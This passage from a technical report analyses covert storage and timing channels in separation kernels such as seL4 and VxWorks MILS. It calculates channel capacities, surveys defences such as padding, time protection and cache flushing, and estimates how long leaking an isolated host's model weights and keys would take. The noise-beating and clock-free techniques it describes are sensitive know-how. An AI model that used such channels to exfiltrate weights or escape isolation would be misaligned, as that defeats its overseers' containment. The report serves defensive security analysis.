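- Links between partitions are permanent. seL4 deletes an object when a program deletes the last reference to it, so a partition could otherwise learn whether another partition still held one. The set-up program keeps a spare copy of every reference that crosses a partition boundary, in a place that no partition can reach.
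- One-way links use shared memory or asynchronous notifications, whose sender never waits for the receiver. The ordinary synchronous messages make the sender wait, so information flows both ways.
- Devices cannot use direct memory access.

The last condition would be hard to meet on the example host, because the accelerator chips that run large models normally fetch their data by direct memory access. Murray and colleagues suggested that hardware that restricts a device's memory access might let them relax the condition.

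They also had to rule out the equivalent of the "queue full" reply, so they proved that the sender of an asynchronous notification sees the same result whatever state the receiving end is in. This was among the hardest parts of the work. They also proved that nothing carries over in the saved processor registers or in a page of memory that the kernel passes from one partition to the next. The C code stayed the same apart from the new scheduler and one minor change to simplify the proof. The proof therefore did less to improve the kernel than to provide strong evidence that seL4, configured correctly, was already secure against these channels.

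The theorem does not cover timing channels. A partition can start a system call just before its turn ends, which delays the next partition. Partitions may also signal through a shared cache. Murray and colleagues left both problems to other methods. The proof can also miss a storage channel in hardware that the formal model omits. If engineers moved seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgot to clear them between turns, one partition could leave data there for another, and the proof might still hold.

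The original proof covered older 32-bit Arm processors. Researchers later extended it to RISC-V, an open processor design (*Proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality established for RISC-V*). Most recently, Proofcraft, a company that works on seL4's verification, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, and the seL4 Foundation published the result.

According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, developers no longer have to trust the compiler either if they use moderate optimisation settings, because an automatic tool checks the compiled kernel against the source code. The group still excludes timing channels from the confidentiality proof and acknowledges that its hardware model does not capture every way information can leak.

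seL4 is not the only kernel with a machine-checked proof. *Formalization of security* (2026) also lists one for a simple separation kernel on ARMv7 processors. INTEGRITY-178B, a commercial real-time operating system, has one too, but it applies to a detailed model that engineers wrote by hand. They connected the model to the code by careful informal argument, so an error in the code could escape the proof.

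### The manual review of VxWorks MILS

Wind River, which makes the commercial separation kernel VxWorks MILS, relied on human reviewers to rule out storage channels. *Timing Covert Channel Analysis of the VxWorks MILS Embedded Hypervisor* (Cotroneo, De Simone and Natella, 2021) describes the evidence that the company prepared, with help from an outside firm, Verocel, for a Common Criteria evaluation.

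The kernel has only 24 system calls, which partitions use to request services from it. For each call, the reviewers used a purpose-built tool to find every path the processor could take through the code. They listed every kernel variable the code reads or writes along those paths and inspected each access by hand. For each variable, they then had to argue that it could not retain information from the calling partition that another partition could later retrieve, for instance through a different system call that reused the same memory.

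Wind River's review resembles the shared resource matrix, with system calls as the operations and kernel variables as the attributes. The reviewers worked from the code, so they avoided the gaps the Center found in the Xenix manuals. Such a detailed search was feasible because there were few system calls. But the reviewers had to judge for themselves whether each variable was safe. In seL4, a theorem prover checked every step of the argument, and the team can rerun the check whenever the code changes, whereas Wind River would have to repeat the affected parts of its review by hand.

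Cotroneo and colleagues considered the vendor's arguments sound but pointed out that no tests supported them. They wrote that manual reviews are prone to human error and very costly to repeat. Their own experiments dealt with timing channels, so they neither confirmed nor contradicted the review of storage channels.

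## How the capacity of a covert channel is calculated

Once analysts have found a covert channel, they need to know its rate before they can compare it with a limit. The rate depends on how many different messages the sender can produce in a given time and how reliably the receiver can tell them apart. Evaluators called this rate "bandwidth". Millen pointed out that bandwidth is a property of analogue signals, measured in hertz, and took the loose use of the word as a hint that the evaluation process was not very rigorous.

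### Counting the possible messages

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined the capacity of a noiseless channel by counting messages. Let N(T) be the number of different messages that take exactly time T to send. The capacity C is the value that

log₂ N(T) ÷ T

approaches as T grows. The logarithm converts a number of messages into a number of bits. For example, a teleprinter with 32 symbols of equal length sends 5 bits per symbol, because 2⁵ = 32, so at n symbols per second its capacity is 5n bits per second.

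Covert signals often take unequal times. A system call that fails may return sooner than one that succeeds, and in a timing channel the delay is itself the signal. Suppose the symbols take times t₁, t₂, … tₙ and the sender can use them in any order. Every message ends in one of these symbols, so the number of messages of length t is

N(t) = N(t − t₁) + N(t − t₂) + … + N(t − tₙ).

Shannon showed that N(t) then grows roughly as X^t, where X is the largest real solution of

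X^(−t₁) + X^(−t₂) + … + X^(−tₙ) = 1,

and that the capacity is C = log₂ X. Millen applied this rule to covert channels in 1989. The National Computer Security Center recommended his method for class A1.

The simplest case has two symbols, one lasting one tick of a clock and the other two ticks. The equation is X⁻¹ + X⁻² = 1. Multiplying both sides by X² gives X² = X + 1, and the positive solution is

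X = (1 + √5) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.618.

The capacity is log₂ 1.618, or about 0.694 bits per tick. If a tick lasts 10 milliseconds, the channel can carry about 69 bits per second. There are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 possible messages lasting 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 ticks, and the ratio between neighbouring counts approaches 1.618, which confirms the result.

A sender who used the two symbols equally often would need 1.5 ticks per bit, or 0.667 bits per tick. The best code uses the short symbol for about 62 per cent of symbols. Each symbol then carries slightly less than one bit, but the average symbol takes enough less time that the sender transmits more bits per tick.

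Moskowitz and Miller corrected a detail of Shannon's definition in *Simple Timing Channels* (1994). If the symbols take two and four ticks, no message can last an odd number of ticks, so log₂ N(T) ÷ T does not approach a single value as T grows. They defined capacity as the highest value the ratio keeps approaching, and proved that the rule C = log₂ X still holds.

### From system calls to bits per second

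In many storage channels, the time a signal takes depends on the state that the previous signal left behind. The Center's guide therefore gives a channel two states and four signal times. Let a and d be the times of the signals that leave the state unchanged, and b and c the times of those that change it. X is then the largest solution of

(1 − X^(−a)) × (1 − X^(−d)) = X^(−(b + c)),

and the capacity is again log₂ X.

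The guide also gives a simpler estimate, which Tsai and Gligor published in 1988:

B = b ÷ (Tr + Ts + 2Tcs).

Here b is the number of bits per signal, usually 1. Ts is the average time the sender takes to set the shared variable, and Tr is the average time the receiver takes to read it and prepare for the next signal. Tcs is the time the machine takes to switch from one program to the other, which happens twice per signal. The formula assumes that zeros and ones are equally common and take equally long to set.

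The Center applied both methods to two channels in Secure Xenix, using timings from an IBM PS/2 computer. The first channel uses the inode table, a kernel table of files in use. The sender fills the table or leaves a space, and the receiver tries to open a file. The second is the UNIX directory channel described earlier. A refused attempt to remove a directory takes about 3 seconds, while a successful one takes less than half a second, including the time to recreate the directory.

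| Channel | Signal times (milliseconds) | Simple estimate (bits per second) | Millen's method (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inode table | 18, 18.2, 18.4 and 30 | 47.28 | 47.63 |
| Directory | 446, 468, 3,026 and 3,056 | 0.572 | 0.744 |

The guide gives the directory channel's capacity under Millen's method as 0.512 bits per second, but this is a mistake. Its own solution, X = 1.00051598 per millisecond, gives 0.744 bits per second. The printed figure is also lower than the rate of one particular code, which is impossible because capacity is the maximum rate over all codes.

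The two methods give nearly the same result for the inode table because three of the four signals take almost the same time. For the directory, the simple estimate is 23 per cent too low because an attacker can send the fast signals more often. The Center found that the methods differed by at most 20 per cent when zeros and ones took similar times, and warned that the difference could be much larger when they did not.

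This matters when developers slow a channel down. They often add the delay only where a system call returns an error, because legitimate programs seldom reach that point. Suppose one signal takes 20 milliseconds and the delay lengthens the other to one second. The average is 510 milliseconds, so the simple estimate is about 2 bits per second. Solving X⁻²⁰ + X⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1 gives about 4.2 bits per second, so the channel would still be about twice as fast as the developers thought.

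### Adding noise

So far the receiver has read every signal correctly. The standard model of a channel with errors is the binary symmetric channel, in which each bit arrives inverted with probability p. Its capacity is

C = 1 − H(p) bits per use, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The entropy, H(p), measures how uncertain the receiver remains about each bit. With a 10 per cent error rate, H is 0.469 and the capacity is 0.531 bits per use, so errors remove almost half the capacity. With a 40 per cent error rate, H is 0.971 and the capacity is only 0.029 bits per use. At 50 per cent, the capacity is zero because the receiver can do no better than guess.

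*Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) derives this formula for a machine that stores a single bit, which any of three users can flip. One user is the sender and another is the receiver. Each reading gives the receiver a full bit about the sender's actions if the receiver knows what the third user did, and nothing if the third user's flips are completely unpredictable. Noninterference fails in both cases because it implicitly allows that every other user may be helping the attacker.

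The calculated capacity of a covert channel on the same machine can range from zero to its maximum, depending on what the analyst assumes about other programs. The National Computer Security Center reported that other programs can reduce a channel's rate by up to about 75 per cent, although developers were to ignore this loss when calculating the maximum rate. *Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems* (Shieh, 1999) measured maximum rates on Secure Xenix that were lower than the estimates, and attributed the difference to noise and the load from other users.

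If every use of the channel takes the same time, the analyst converts bits per use into bits per second by multiplying by the number of uses per second. If some symbols take longer to send than others, the analyst instead divides the average information per symbol by the average time per symbol, and looks for the mix of symbols that gives the highest rate.

### A channel between scheduled partitions

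Suppose the example host gains a fourth partition for maintenance, and the kernel gives each partition a turn of 100 milliseconds in a fixed order. A full cycle takes 400 milliseconds. During its turn, a malicious program in the key partition either disturbs some shared resource or leaves it alone, and a program in the network partition checks the resource when its own turn comes. One binary signal per cycle gives at most

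1 bit ÷ 0.4 seconds = 2.5 bits per second.

With a 10 per cent error rate, the capacity falls to 1.33 bits per second. With 40 per cent, it falls to 0.073 bits per second, or about one bit every 14 seconds.

The sender can reduce errors caused by noise by repeating each bit in several cycles while the receiver takes a majority vote. At a 10 per cent error rate, sending each bit three times reduces errors to 2.8 per cent but cuts the transmission rate to 0.83 bits per second. Sending it five times reduces errors to 0.9 per cent and the transmission rate to 0.5 bits per second. Better codes achieve the same reduction in errors with less loss of speed. Shannon's theory guarantees that some code can come arbitrarily close to 1.33 bits per second with arbitrarily few errors, although it may need long blocks of data.

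Repeated measurements within a single turn are much more useful to the attacker, because they take no extra cycles. The receiver has 100 milliseconds and may be able to check the resource many times. If the errors are independent, a majority vote has this effect:

| Error rate of one reading | One reading per turn | Three readings per turn | 101 readings per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.33 bits per second | 2.04 bits per second | 2.50 bits per second |
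| 40 per cent | 0.07 bits per second | 0.16 bits per second | 2.15 bits per second |

Even if each reading is wrong 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote over a hundred readings restores most of the channel's noiseless capacity. The vote does not help if all the readings share the same error, as happens, for example, when another partition disturbs the resource before the receiver's turn begins. An analyst therefore has to find out where the noise comes from as well as how large it is.

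### Why estimates can be too low

The formulas are exact, but their results depend on timings and signals that the analyst has to supply. Asarin and Dima (2010) made this point about an early finite-state model of covert channels, in which the time needed to send a bit was assumed to be known.

Even a careful analyst may choose a worse code than the attacker. Moskowitz and Miller examined a database in which a low program writes a record, commits the change, reads the record back and notes how long this took. Each of the four operations takes one unit of time, and a high program can delay the commit by one more unit. If the unit is a millisecond, the signals last 4 and 5 milliseconds and the capacity is 223 bits per second. The researchers who first described the channel had based their worst case on these two signals, but Moskowitz and Miller showed that the capacity rises to 465 bits per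 second if the high program can delay the commit by any whole number of milliseconds.

Shieh found a similar problem with process identifiers, the numbers that an operating system gives to running programs. If the system issues them in order, the receiver can start two programs and see how many the sender started in between. An analyst might count this as one bit, for "none" or "some", but a number from 0 to 7 carries three bits. Larger numbers carry more bits but take longer to send, so the rate peaks at a certain size. By Shieh's formula, if the rest of each exchange takes 50 times as long as starting one program, sending five bits at a time roughly triples the rate compared with sending one.

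The limit of 2.5 bits per second in the example above depends on a similar assumption, that the receiver can reliably distinguish only two levels of disturbance. If it could distinguish 16, each cycle would carry 4 bits and the channel would reach 10 bits per second.

An analyst who times the wrong system calls can overestimate or underestimate a channel's capacity. The Center found that programs could usually change or read a covert channel variable in UNIX through 10 to 40 system calls, and the analyst has to pick the fastest ones that work. In Shieh's measurements, the call that changes a file's size took 0.4 milliseconds to enlarge a file and 420 to shrink it. Only shrinking frees disk blocks, so an analyst who used the faster time for a channel based on free blocks would greatly overestimate its rate. Developers might then slow down legitimate programs for no benefit.

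Faster hardware raises the rate even if the software stays the same. If every operation takes a tenth of the time, a channel limited by those operations becomes ten times faster. Moskowitz and Miller warned that a small difference in capacity on one year's machine could be a severe problem on the next year's. For this reason the Center recommended delays that administrators can adjust when they move a system to new hardware. A fixed schedule gives some protection, because a faster processor does not shorten the cycle. But a faster processor does let the receiver take more readings in each turn, and perhaps distinguish more levels.

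### Several channels at once

An attacker may also combine channels. The Center's simplest approximation ignores the time spent switching between programs and adds the rates of all the channels the attacker can use in parallel. The sum is an upper limit, and the actual rate can be lower if the channels depend on each other. Shieh gave the example of a UNIX call that checks three kernel tables in order and stops at the first full one. The receiver can see four outcomes: no table is full, or the call stopped at the first, second or third. Four outcomes carry 2 bits, while three independent tables would carry 3. In general, N tables checked in this way carry log₂(N + 1) bits per use.

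Combining channels is especially easy on a machine with a fixed schedule, because the sender and receiver spend most of each cycle waiting. If ten independent resources can each carry one bit per cycle, and both programs can use all ten during their turns, their combined capacity is 25 bits per second.

Some channels carry a fixed amount of data and then disappear, for instance because the sender uses up something that the kernel never replaces. The Center called these transient channels. A long-run rate does not describe them, so the analyst has to work out how much they can leak in total and whether that is enough to leak the secret.

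## Timing channels between partitions

The seL4 proof does not cover timing channels, which need other methods. *Formal Methods and Automated Tool for Timing-Channel Identification in TCB Source Code* (He and Gligor, 1992) lists the minimum conditions for a timing channel. The sender must be able to alter the system's state in a way that affects when or how fast the receiver runs. The receiver also needs a time source, and the sender and receiver need a way to synchronise.

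Kemmerer's earlier conditions were stricter, requiring both programs to use the same resource and have a clock. He and Gligor gave a counterexample in which the sender uses up a resource that other programs in the scheduling queue need. This changes how long those programs run, and therefore when the receiver further back in the queue gets its turn. The receiver never uses the resource, and the sender needs no clock.

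### How one partition delays another

Many real-time systems give the processor to whichever task has the highest priority. Under rate-monotonic scheduling, a common method, tasks that run more often have higher priority. In *Covert Timing Channel Analysis of Rate Monotonic Real-Time Scheduling Algorithm*, Son and Alves-Foss showed that a frequent task can signal to a less frequent one by varying how much work it does. Suppose the sender's task starts every 10 milliseconds and runs for either 1 or 3 milliseconds, while the receiver's task starts every 20 milliseconds and needs 5 milliseconds of processor time. The receiver finishes after 6 or 8 milliseconds, depending on the sender, so it receives one bit every 20 milliseconds, or 50 bits per second. They proved that in some configurations a channel remains however much noise a third task adds. There is no channel if the receiver's task is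 the most frequent, because it never waits for the sender.

The kernel can carry a signal too, because it runs on behalf of every partition. Ge, Yarom and colleagues demonstrated this in *Time Protection* (2019), using seL4 on an Intel processor. They divided the processor's cache between a sending program and a receiving program, but both still used the same copy of the kernel. The sender made one of three system calls or none, and each choice left different parts of the kernel's code in the cache. The receiver could partly tell the choices apart by timing its own memory accesses. It gained 0.79 bits every 2 milliseconds, or 395 bits per second, enough to leak the example host's 256-bit key in less than a second.

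Device interrupts can also leak information between partitions. A sender can set a timer to go off during the receiver's turn, and the kernel then briefly pauses the receiver to handle the interrupt. Ge and colleagues measured a leak of 0.9 bits per turn from the timing of these pauses.

Caches cause most of the known timing channels, because one program can slow another down by displacing its data. Each processor core has its own small caches, which the partitions on that core use in turn, while several cores usually share a larger last-level cache. Other parts of a core also retain traces of earlier programs, including the branch predictor, which guesses the next instruction. The buses that connect cores to memory can carry a signal between partitions that run at the same time, even though they retain nothing, because one partition's traffic reduces the bandwidth left for the other.

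An operating system's software caches can also carry a timing channel. Schmidt, Hanspach and Keller (2015), in *A Case Study on Covert Channel Establishment via Software Caches*, built one through a file-system cache on Genode, a framework for assembling an operating system from isolated components on a microkernel. The system's policy forbade the sender and receiver to communicate, but both used the same file service. The sender either filled the cache with its own file or did nothing, and the receiver timed how long a different file took to read. The channel carried 2.27 bits per second with a 2-megabyte cache, but only 0.15 with a 64-megabyte cache, because the larger cache took longer to fill. Even at the lower rate, the channel would leak the example host's key in about half an hour.

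Schmidt and colleagues could disrupt the channel by clearing the cache at fixed intervals, but a sender could counter this by transmitting every bit three times, at a third of the speed. The researchers concluded that only removing the shared cache would rule out this type of channel, but that doing so would slow access to files.

### Fixed schedules and padded switches

A fixed schedule closes the channel that Son and Alves-Foss found. Each partition gets the processor for the same length of time in every cycle, even if it has no work to do, so the sender cannot change when the receiver's turn starts. The kernel cannot give unused time to another partition, so some processor capacity is wasted. Son and Alves-Foss objected that fixed turns may also conflict with real-time scheduling, because an urgent task may miss its deadline while it waits. Aircraft systems that follow ARINC 653 accept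 this restriction, and their designers plan the schedule around the deadlines.

A system call made just before the end of a turn can still delay the next partition. The kernel can hide the delay by padding, which means waiting after each switch until a fixed time has passed. The fixed time has to exceed the longest switch that any partition can cause, or the receiver can detect the switches that overrun it.

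Padding takes time from every partition. If turns last 100 milliseconds, switches of 10 milliseconds use about 9 per cent of the processor's time, while switches of 10 microseconds use about 0.01 per cent. Designers therefore have good reason to choose the shortest padding that works, which requires knowing the longest time a switch can take.

### The VxWorks MILS experiment

VxWorks MILS combines a fixed schedule with padded switches. Wind River's evidence that this prevents timing channels consisted of design arguments and manual review. Cotroneo and colleagues tested it in cooperation with a licensed Common Criteria laboratory.

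The test system had four kinds of partition: a sender, a receiver, one that ran an ordinary workload under Linux, and one that recorded the results. During an attack, the sender kept the kernel busy with memory-management calls as the sender's turn ended. The receiver recorded the time between the starts of its own turns, which should have been constant.

Most of the tests ran on an emulator, a program that imitates the hardware, here a PowerPC board called the MPC8548. The researchers varied four settings:

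| Setting | Values tested |
|---|---|
| Padded length of a switch | 10 milliseconds, 10 microseconds, 1 microsecond |
| Timer interrupts in each partition | 10 or 1,000 per second |
| Partitions with ordinary workloads | 1 or 50 |
| Emulated processor speed | Fast, medium, slow |

These values give 36 configurations. The researchers tested each one three times with the attack and three times without it, for 15 minutes per run. That makes 216 runs, or 54 hours of operation.

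For each configuration they used a t-test, which checks whether two sets of measurements have different averages. The attack caused a detectable delay only at the fastest emulated speed with the switch padded to 10 microseconds or less. The result was the same in every repetition. They found no such difference between two runs without an attack. At the medium and slow speeds they found no significant effect, even with padding of 1 microsecond.

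The medium speed was the closest match to the real board. Cotroneo and colleagues also ran experiments on that board and found that long enough padding prevented the channel. The positive result therefore applies to a faster processor than the one in the certified test environment. It is a reason for caution when moving a tested configuration to new hardware, but it does not show that the original board leaks.

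The emulator also makes it hard to tell what caused the delay. Cotroneo and colleagues suggested that the sender's calls might have flushed the cache and slowed the kernel, or that the kernel might have been running code that it could not interrupt. They did not separate these two explanations. The emulator assigns each instruction a fixed amount of virtual time (1, 2 or 4 nanoseconds, depending on its speed setting), so its timing is a poor guide to the effects of a real cache. A real processor of similar speed might show a larger delay, a smaller one or none.

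With enough measurements, a t-test can detect a difference in averages that is far too small to read from any single turn. It can also miss a channel, because a sender that made some turns early and others late could leave the average unchanged and still send a message in the pattern. The negative results therefore show only that this attack did not shift the average by a detectable amount. Among 36 comparisons at the 95 per cent level, one or two would look significant by chance, although a chance result would be unlikely to recur in all three repetitions.

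The researchers did not send a message through the channel or measure its bit rate. They wrote that an attacker could use the delays to infer bits "over a long run". Their calibration runs used 100-millisecond turns. If the main experiments did too, the channel could carry at most 2.5 bits per second, as in the earlier example with four partitions and two distinguishable signals. The actual rate could be much lower, because the receiver might need hundreds of cycles to recognise one bit.

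The experiment also doesn't establish the shortest safe padding. At the fastest speed, 10 microseconds was too short and 10 milliseconds was enough, but Cotroneo and colleagues tested nothing in between. The shortest safe value could be anywhere in that thousandfold range, and the overhead could be anywhere from negligible to about 9 per cent. The researchers recommended that system designers run the same kind of test on their own configurations.

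### Time protection

Padding hides how long a switch takes, but the next partition can still find traces of the last one in the caches. Ge and colleagues proposed that operating systems should prevent this as routinely as they keep partitions out of each other's memory. They called the combined measures "time protection" and built them into an experimental version of seL4:

- When the kernel switches partitions, it flushes the caches and predictors that belong to the core.
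- Each partition has its own copy of the kernel. The copies share only about 9.5 kilobytes of data per core, which the kernel loads into the cache before every return to a partition, so that their condition is always the same.
- The kernel pads every switch, including the flush, to its worst-case length.
- While a partition runs, the kernel blocks all interrupts that belong to other partitions.
- The kernel divides the larger caches between partitions by a method called colouring.

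Colouring works because a memory address determines which part of a large cache can hold its contents. The kernel groups pages of memory into "colours" that occupy separate parts of the cache, and gives each partition different colours. For a cache of size S, in which each address has w possible places, and a page size of P,

number of colours = S ÷ (w × P).

The Intel processor in the experiment had 4-kilobyte pages and a 256-kilobyte, 8-way second-level cache, which gives 8 colours. Its 32-kilobyte first-level data cache has only one colour, so the kernel cannot divide it and has to flush it.

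To measure leakage, Ge and colleagues sent random signals and calculated how many bits, on average, each measurement revealed. Noise makes this figure slightly positive even if there is no channel. They therefore shuffled the results 100 times to break any link between signal and measurement, and worked out how large a figure chance alone would produce. A selection of their results, in bits per signal, is as follows:

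| Channel | Processor | No protection | Time protection | Limit of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | Intel | 4.0 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| First-level instruction cache | Arm | 2.5 | 0.0049 | 0.0052 |
| Second-level cache | Intel | 2.7 | 0.0505 | 0.0037 |
| Shared kernel code | Intel | 0.79 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |
| Length of the switch | Arm | 1.4 | 0.21 | 0.237 |
| Interrupts | Intel | 0.9 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |

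The second-level cache on the Intel processor still leaked. Turning off the data prefetcher, which loads data before a program needs it, reduced the leak to 0.0064 bits, just above the limit expected from chance. Ge and colleagues attributed the remaining leak to an instruction prefetcher that they could neither flush nor turn off. They could close the channel only by flushing the whole cache hierarchy.

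The figure for shared kernel code is also above the limit of chance, but the measuring tool could not give conclusive results below about 0.001 bits. Ge and colleagues considered any channel that small negligible. At one signal every 2 milliseconds, though, 0.001 bits per signal is 0.5 bits per second, which would leak a 256-bit key in under nine minutes. The result for switch length on Arm is weaker evidence than the others because the limit of chance is so high.

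Time protection added little overhead on these machines. With turns of 10 milliseconds, the longer switches took about 0.3 per cent of the processor's time, compared with 3 to 4 per cent for flushing every cache. Padding them took about 60 microseconds. Programs also ran more slowly because each had only part of the cache. On standard benchmarks run with half the cache, the slowdown, including padding, averaged 3.4 per cent on Intel and 1.1 per cent on Arm, with worst cases of 11 and 7 per cent.

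In all these covert channel tests, the sender and receiver took turns on one core. Ge and colleagues excluded cases where the two ran on different cores because no mainstream processor could strictly divide the bandwidth of its buses. To confine a malicious program, the system must run on a single core or let only one partition run at a time across all cores. The example host could hardly work that way, because it would have to stop serving the model whenever the network partition ran.

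### Hardware support and proofs

An operating system can flush only what the processor lets it flush. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) adds a flush instruction, fence.t, to an open-source RISC-V processor. Without protection, the first-level data cache leaked more than 1.6 bits per signal. At that rate, two programs alternating in 1-millisecond turns would leak a 256-bit key in less than 320 milliseconds.

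The first version of the instruction flushed the caches, branch predictors and other parts that researchers already knew to leak. Some leakage remained, partly because the flush did not reset a small random-number generator that the cache used to choose which data to replace. The second version also reset that generator and several similar parts, but a channel still reappeared occasionally because the parts did not all reset at the same instant, so information could pass from one that still held it to one that was already clean.

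The third version instead cleared everything in the core except the state that programs need to continue, so the designers did not have to identify every leaking part in advance. Wistoff and colleagues reported that this closed all the channels they tested. One of their ten measurements was 0.0135 bits, too close to the 0.0134-bit limit expected from chance to tell whether a leak remained.

The flush created a new channel. Before clearing the data cache, the processor has to save any changed data, which takes longer if the sender has changed more. Without padding, the receiver could learn almost 8 bits per turn from the length of the switch, the most this test could reveal. Padding stopped the length from depending on how much the sender had changed. For a processor running at 1 gigahertz with 1,000 switches per second, the whole mechanism took up about 2.1 per cent of its time, or 0.3 per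 cent with a type of cache that saves changes immediately.

In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) extended the method to the OpenC910, a commercial processor design that reorders instructions to run faster and so has much more hidden state. They needed only one new instruction, because the processor could already clear most of its caches and predictors. Benchmarks slowed by 1.0 per cent on average and by at most 1.6 per cent. They published leakage results for two caches and one branch predictor, and found no remaining channel in any of them. Both teams tested their designs on reprogrammable chips at 50 megahertz and left leakage between cores out of scope.

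Measurements like these can reveal a channel but cannot prove that none exists. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes work towards a proof for seL4 that would extend its guarantees from storage channels to timing channels. Such a proof depends on a hardware contract that lets the kernel completely flush or divide every shared part of the processor that could affect timing. The prefetcher in Ge and colleagues' Intel machine would have broken that contract. In 2024 time protection was still experimental, and the standard seL4 kernel did not include it.

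### Imprecise clocks and delayed acknowledgements

A defender who cannot remove the delays can try to make them harder to measure. Wei-Ming Hu proposed this in the early 1990s under the name "fuzzy time". The kernel makes its clock tick at random intervals and randomises when it notifies programs of events, so the receiver cannot time anything precisely.

An imprecise clock, like other noise, slows a channel without closing it. Suppose the sender's signal changes a delay by 0.1 milliseconds and the clock has a random error of about 1 millisecond. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the receiver must average about 2,200 readings to identify one bit with 99 per cent accuracy. At one reading per 400-millisecond cycle, each bit takes almost 15 minutes and the example host's key takes about two and a half days. A receiver that can take many readings in each turn would need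 far less time.

The main drawback of fuzzy time is its effect on legitimate programs. He and Gligor pointed out that it disrupts the synchronisation they rely on, and thought it suitable only where timing channels were the main concern. Son and Alves-Foss ruled it out for real-time tasks, which need an accurate clock. Cotroneo and colleagues considered denying untrusted partitions an accurate clock on VxWorks MILS, but thought this could be too restrictive for many applications.

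The receiver may have other sources of time. The clock can be outside the system, as He and Gligor noted, and the network partition of the example host could use the arrival of outside messages as a clock. Researchers have also developed cache attacks that need no clock, a line of work that *PhotoFinish* (2026) continues. A defender therefore cannot assume that a receiver without a precise clock is harmless.

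The US Naval Research Laboratory's Network Pump applies randomness more narrowly, to a one-way link that needs acknowledgements. The Pump is a trusted buffer between a low-security sender and a high-security receiver. With an ordinary buffer, a malicious program on the high side could signal to the low side by varying how fast it reads messages, which would change how fast the low side receives acknowledgements. The Pump acknowledges each message itself, after a random delay. It bases the average delay on the high side's recent reading speed so that the buffer does not overflow.

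The high side can still influence the average, but only gradually. If the Pump averages over the last 30 messages, delaying one message by 30 milliseconds moves the average by 1 millisecond, which the random variation may hide. Averaging over more messages reduces the leak but makes the Pump adapt more slowly when the high side really is busy. Unlike the lossy link described earlier for the example host, the Pump delivers every message, but it leaks a small amount of information to do so.

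### Measured rates on current hardware

The timing channels above carry between a fraction of a bit and a few hundred bits per second. Researchers have recently found much faster ones, mostly between programs running at the same time on the same chip.

Three of the studies deal with processors and their caches. In *On Abnormal Execution Timing of Conditional Jump Instructions* (2026), the sender and receiver ran on different cores of one machine. *Demoting Security via Exploitation of Cache Demote Operation* (2025) examines a new Intel instruction that moves data between caches. *Exploiting Decompression Latency for Covert Channels in Inter-Line-Compressed LLCs* (2026) examines a last-level cache that stores compressed data. *RogueRFM* (2025) and *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) concern defences against RowHammer, a fault in which repeated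 access to one row of memory corrupts its neighbours. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) compares three generations of Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) tests two separate GPUs in one server.

| Shared resource | Rate (bits per second) | Error rate |
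|---|---|---|
| One H100 GPU | 44 million | Below 1% |
| One A100 GPU | 27 million | Below 1% |
| One V100 GPU | 20 million | Below 1% |
| Processor, different cores | 16.1 million | 4.5% |
| Compressed last-level cache | 2.9 million | 0.98% |
| Cache, new Intel instruction | 2.9 million | 0.018% |
| Memory refresh commands (simulated) | About 500,000 | None without other programs |
| Memory with a RowHammer defence | 46,700 after allowing for errors | 4% |
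| Host memory shared by two GPUs | 20 to 50 | 0 to 2% |

The H100 figure is 440,000 times the rate that the Orange Book called "high". At the H100 speed, leaking the example host's 500 gigabytes of weights would take about 25 hours.

These are peak rates under favourable conditions. The GPU tests placed a sender and a receiver on each of the chip's processing units (132 on the H100), so each unit carried about 330,000 bits per second. An attacker with access to fewer units would get a proportionally lower rate. In the test between processor cores, the receiver got a signal whenever the sender's code started and stopped, although the study lists other ways to synchronise.

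Other programs can reduce the rates considerably. In the simulation of memory refresh commands, accuracy fell to about 85 per cent when one other program was running. If the errors were random, the channel's capacity would drop from about 500,000 to about 200,000 bits per second. The RowHammer channel was less affected, staying above 20,900 bits per second until the noise was very intense. Sending three levels instead of two gave the 46,700 bits per second in the table, but with four levels the error rate rose to 29 per cent and the capacity fell to 10,100 bits per second.

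Newer hardware is not necessarily harder to exploit. On the GPUs, the rate rose with every generation because the chips had more processing units and each unit could signal faster. Cache compression, which is designed to fit more data into the cache, also created a channel 13 times as fast as a conventional cache channel tested at a similar error rate.

If the owner of the example host gives each GPU to a single partition, a sender and receiver can no longer share a chip, which removes the channels of 20 to 44 million bits per second. The channel through host memory remains, so the slowest entry in the table may be the most useful to a designer. This channel carried a random 512-bit message at 20 bits per second without errors, but at 100 bits per second about 9 per cent of the bits were wrong. At 20 bits per second, a 256-bit key would take about 13 seconds to send.

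Separate GPUs may still share a direct link. *NVBleed* (2025) demonstrated covert channels over NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs, on two multi-GPU systems, with the sending and receiving programs inside one virtual machine. The study did not test the later version of NVLink used with the A100, so an owner who connects GPUs from different partitions with that version would have to measure the channel or leave the link out.

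## Why slow channels matter less for large weights

How much a covert channel threatens the example host depends on the size of the secret as well as the speed of the channel. The shortest possible time for a theft is

time = size of the secret ÷ rate.

For the 500 gigabytes, or 4 × 10¹² bits, in the weights partition, this gives:

| Rate | Time to move the weights |
|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | About 1,270 years |
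| 10,000 bits per second | About 12.7 years |
| 1 megabit per second | About 46 days |
| 100 megabits per second | About 11 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | About 67 minutes |

Many channels that evaluators find in separation kernels are closest to the first row. Ge and colleagues measured a channel through seL4's shared kernel code at 395 bits per second, and even that one would take about 320 years to leak the weights.

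A slow theft gives the developer time to detect the sender or replace the model before the copy is complete, and an incomplete copy is of little use. A thief with a tenth of a model's weights normally cannot run the model, because every request has to pass through all of its layers, whereas a thief who stole 18 of the satellite images in the National Computer Security Center's example could use all 18.

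The owner can also apply the Center's method for setting limits to the weights. If the model will be worth stealing for two years, the limit is

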